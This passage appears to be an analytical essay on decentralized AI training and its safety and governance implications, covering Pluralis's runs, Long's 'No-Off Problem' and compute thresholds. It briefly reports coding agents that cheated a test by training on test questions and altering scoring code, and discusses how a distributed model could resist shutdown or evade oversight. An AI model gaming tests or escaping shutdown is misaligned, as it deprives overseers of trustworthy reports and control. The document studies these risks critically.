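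Avraham and colleagues argue that slow connections become less of a problem as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of the messages between stages but quadruples the computation in each stage, so each machine has more time to send its data while it works. This is simple arithmetic and probably right, though Pluralis has not yet published a large run that tests it.

The number of machines is a harder problem. Pluralis-8B used about 104 at a time, so reaching 10²⁶ operations in the same 40 days would take roughly 340,000 similar machines. Pluralis cannot simply add them to the existing stages, because more copies of a stage are harder to keep alike. Although the last stage was the bottleneck in Pluralis-8B, the team limited it to 16 machines because they feared that the copies would drift apart and training would suffer. At 16 machines per stage, 340,000 machines would fill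 more than 20,000 stages, while Covenant-72B has only 80 layers. A frontier run would therefore need much more powerful machines, a much longer schedule, or a way to keep far more copies in agreement.

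## Whether decentralized training makes AI safer

If decentralized training reaches the scale of the leading labs, no single company will control some of the most capable models. In his December 2024 position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Long argues that this would make AI safer overall. He also warns that nobody could switch such a model off, a serious new danger he calls the No-Off Problem.

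### The race between labs

Fear that a rival will get ahead gives AI companies a reason to cut corners on safety. Long expects this pressure to fade once many contributors can together train a bigger model than any company can, because everyone would do better by joining in than by competing.

This only works if the network outgrows every lab, and so far the labs are far ahead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what such training means for regulation, points out that big companies can quickly adopt any technique that helps decentralized training. Epoch AI calls decentralized training a "strictly harder" engineering task than the centralized kind, so a company that uses the same methods in its own data centres should keep an advantage.

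Groups of trainers would probably race each other too. Kryś and colleagues list six startups in this field, including Pluralis, that together had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. In Long's scheme, trainers join the run they expect to earn the most from. A group that spent two months on safety tests before selling access could lose its trainers to a group that skipped them. Long presents this market pressure as an advantage because it steers people toward the most useful models at the lowest cost. But it would also steer them away from any safety work that customers don't pay for.

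### Who would have a say

Long worries most about a few companies controlling what AI models tell people. In his 2024 interview on The Index Podcast, he compared AI to an oil that "injected politics in every machine it went into". His main example is that if most children learn from AI tutors built on one or two models, the makers of those models will shape how a whole generation sees the world. He considered this far more dangerous than someone using AI to make a bioweapon, and he had "major doubts" that regulation could prevent it.

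In the position paper he extends the argument to countries. Most cannot afford to train a frontier model, so they will have to use models that foreign companies design and foreign governments regulate. A small country that contributed computers to a shared training run could get part ownership of the model and some influence over its design.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall, but they agree that cheap, collectively owned models could help people and countries keep some economic and political power. They add a benefit Long does not stress, which is that people who would never give an AI company their private data might let a model train on it if the data stayed on their own machines. The model might then suit local conditions better.

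Long concedes that contributors with more computing power would have more influence, and he does not specify a voting system. If votes were proportional to the computing supplied, a company that supplied 60% could outvote everyone else. A country that supplied 1% would have only 1% of the votes, though that is more influence than most countries have now.

This argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about the race. A network could end the race only if nearly everyone joined it. Its model might then become the single source of knowledge that Long fears, though more people would decide what went into it.

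### Open recipes and harmful retraining

Long goes further in the position paper, where he says that publishing a recipe removes the "entire risk category" of hidden harmful behaviour, whether someone planted it or it developed by accident.

That claim is too strong, because a recipe does not show what a model has learned from it. The labs know their own recipes in full, and their models still surprise them. In the March 2026 newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes a test in which coding agents had to improve small language models. Some agents cheated by training the models on the test questions, and OpenAI's Codex altered the scoring code. The agents' makers presumably did not intend this. A public recipe would help outsiders look for the causes of such behaviour, but they would still have to test the model itself, and Long's network would not let them examine the model's weights.

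Long has a better case on harmful retraining. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards and pass on the result. If nobody can extract the weights, a person who wants a dangerous version has to persuade the other owners to help make it. This is a real advantage over released weights, provided the protection works. It is no advantage over a closed model, whose maker can also refuse. Long's overall conclusion partly depends on changing the comparison in this way:

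| | Closed model | Released weights | Long's planned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the recipe public? | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Who can retrain the model? | The company | Anyone with a copy and enough computing | The owners, by agreement |
| Who can stop it? | The company | Nobody can recall the copies | No single owner |

He says that changes to the model would have to meet agreed standards of safety, but he doesn't explain who would enforce them. On the podcast, he said that people at the big AI companies are honest and well-intentioned, and that corporations still produce bad outcomes because of how they are structured. The same could happen to a network whose owners depend on its revenue. If a customer offered a high price for a version without safeguards, the owners voting on it would have a financial reason to accept. Regulators can fine a company or take its directors to court,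 but it is much harder to do that to thousands of owners in dozens of countries.

### The No-Off Problem

Long ranks the lack of an off switch as the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning. When one company runs a model, he notes, a few people can order its servers switched off or its data centres isolated. Nobody could give such an order in Long's network, and the model would keep running as long as enough machines to hold it stayed online. In his July 2024 essay, Long had listed this same property, as guaranteed access, among the benefits of decentralized training.

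A model that earns a lot of money would be especially hard to stop. An owner who left would give up income, and the model would keep running without them, so each owner has a reason to wait for the others to leave first. New people would also have a reason to join. Long adds that a model able to influence people could use that influence to get more machines, even if it had no awareness or goals of its own.

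He writes that "all participants must agree" to withdraw their machines within a short time. For a split model this is an exaggeration, because the model stops as soon as one stage has no machines left. Suppose a network has 20 stages with 10 machines each, and every machine has the same independent chance q of leaving. The chance that at least one stage loses all its machines is 1 − (1 − q¹⁰)²⁰:

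- If half the machines leave (q = 0.5), the chance is about 2%.
- If 80% leave (q = 0.8), it is about 90%.

So a large majority of participants could probably stop the model without unanimous agreement, as long as they left faster than the others could fill the gaps and nobody restored the missing stage from a saved copy. A split model is easier to stop than one whose participants each hold a full copy, because a single remaining participant could keep running the full copy.

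Outsiders might also be able to stop a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting bad work. This depends on how the network checks contributions, and Long describes two approaches. In the first, contributors put down a deposit, and the network recalculates a sample of their work and destroys the deposit of anyone it catches cheating. A government that wanted to end the run could still decide to accept the loss of its deposits. In the second, each contribution comes with a proof that the calculation was correct. If such proofs took little computation and were nearly perfect, the network would reject all the bad work, and outsiders might have to physically cut communications instead.

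Better checking would therefore protect an ordinary run from vandals, but it would also make it harder for governments to stop a dangerous one. Keeping checks weak for that purpose is a poor safeguard, though, because a competitor or criminal could exploit the same weakness. Long also proposes it only for training, not for a finished model. The choice is theoretical for now because Long found no effective way to prove that calculations were done correctly in frontier-scale training, partly because rounding gives slightly different results when two machines correctly run the same calculation.

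He does not show that the benefits outweigh this risk, nor does he estimate how likely either is. The No-Off Problem would be at its worst if his network succeeded in training the most capable model in the world.

### Rules written for big data centres

Many plans for overseeing AI assume that only a few organizations can train a powerful model, in data centres too large to hide. Governments could then watch those sites, control chip exports to them and, if necessary, shut them down. Long accepted early on that his approach would weaken such plans, writing in the abstract of the workshop version, *Position Paper* (2024), that "decentralization circumvents centralized governance efforts".

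Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has followed the issue in his newsletter, *Import AI*. In issue 393 (2024), he noted that Prime Intellect had trained a 10-billion-weight model on computers in several countries, which challenged the assumption that training happens at a few central sites. In issue 404 (March 2025), he suggested that training a 70-billion-weight model across about ten data centres could undermine monitoring and export controls, but stressed that nobody had done it yet. A month later, in issue 409, he predicted a decentralized training run for a model with 70 to 100 billion weights by December 2025.

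Covenant-72B reached that size by March 2026, so the forecast was roughly right. But Clark pointed out that the run used perhaps 160 chips, while frontier models are trained on tens or hundreds of thousands. He could imagine decentralized training producing many of the models that run on people's own devices, while big data centres still produce the most powerful ones.

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, since policymakers often confuse them. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, as Google and OpenAI already do. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no central body coordinates them. Distributed training will probably help the big companies grow, because it lets them get around limits on the electricity one site can draw. Decentralised training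 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to stop a model, since there may be nobody to hold responsible. Even a model with released weights usually needs a data centre to run at scale, which gives governments somewhere to intervene.

The same methods also make it easier to split a large run into pieces that each look too small to regulate. Some laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the estimate for Covenant-72B and 325 times the total for Pluralis-8B. The threshold counts operations wherever they take place, so a decentralized run could still cross it, but it would be hard to notice the run and find someone responsible for complying. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* had already argued that such thresholds were a reasonable first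 attempt but would not work for stricter rules.

Kryś and colleagues recommend identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads and more research on safeguards built into chips. They also want a proper estimate of how much computing power a decentralized run could gather. They expect export controls to still matter, because decentralized training doesn't reduce the number of chips a model needs. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

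The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in MIRI's proposed treaty, which required countries to register large groups of chips but could have missed many small groups training a model together over the internet. MIRI closed most of the gap by also counting the chips' memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of evasion. A secret frontier training run would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians at any of them might report it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends chip tracking, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and forensic accounting.

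These measures are mainly for catching people who hide. Pluralis advertises its runs, publishes a live dashboard and invites strangers to join, so a government could easily find a run. Stopping it would be harder, because the government would have to find enough of the machines' owners and make them quit. A register of chips would help with that too. It would also help that many of the machines in Pluralis-8B probably came from data centres, because a government can give orders to their operators.

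### Pluralis can still stop its own runs

Pluralis still controlled Pluralis-8B. It could have ended the run by refusing to renew contributors' credentials or by switching off its own machines in the first and last stages. The run was not fully decentralised by Kryś and colleagues' definition, because a central body coordinated it. They wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised.

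The safety benefits Long promises did not exist in that run either. Contributors had no vote on how anyone used or changed the model, and the company apparently had all the weights, so it could have retrained the model on its own. Pluralis would have to give up this control to deliver them, but doing so would also create the No-Off Problem. It could keep an off switch by leaving one stage permanently with a trusted organization, but that organization would then have the power over the model that Long wants nobody to have.

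The rebuilt version of Agora made coordination more centralized, so for now a regulator could stop a Pluralis run just by contacting the company.
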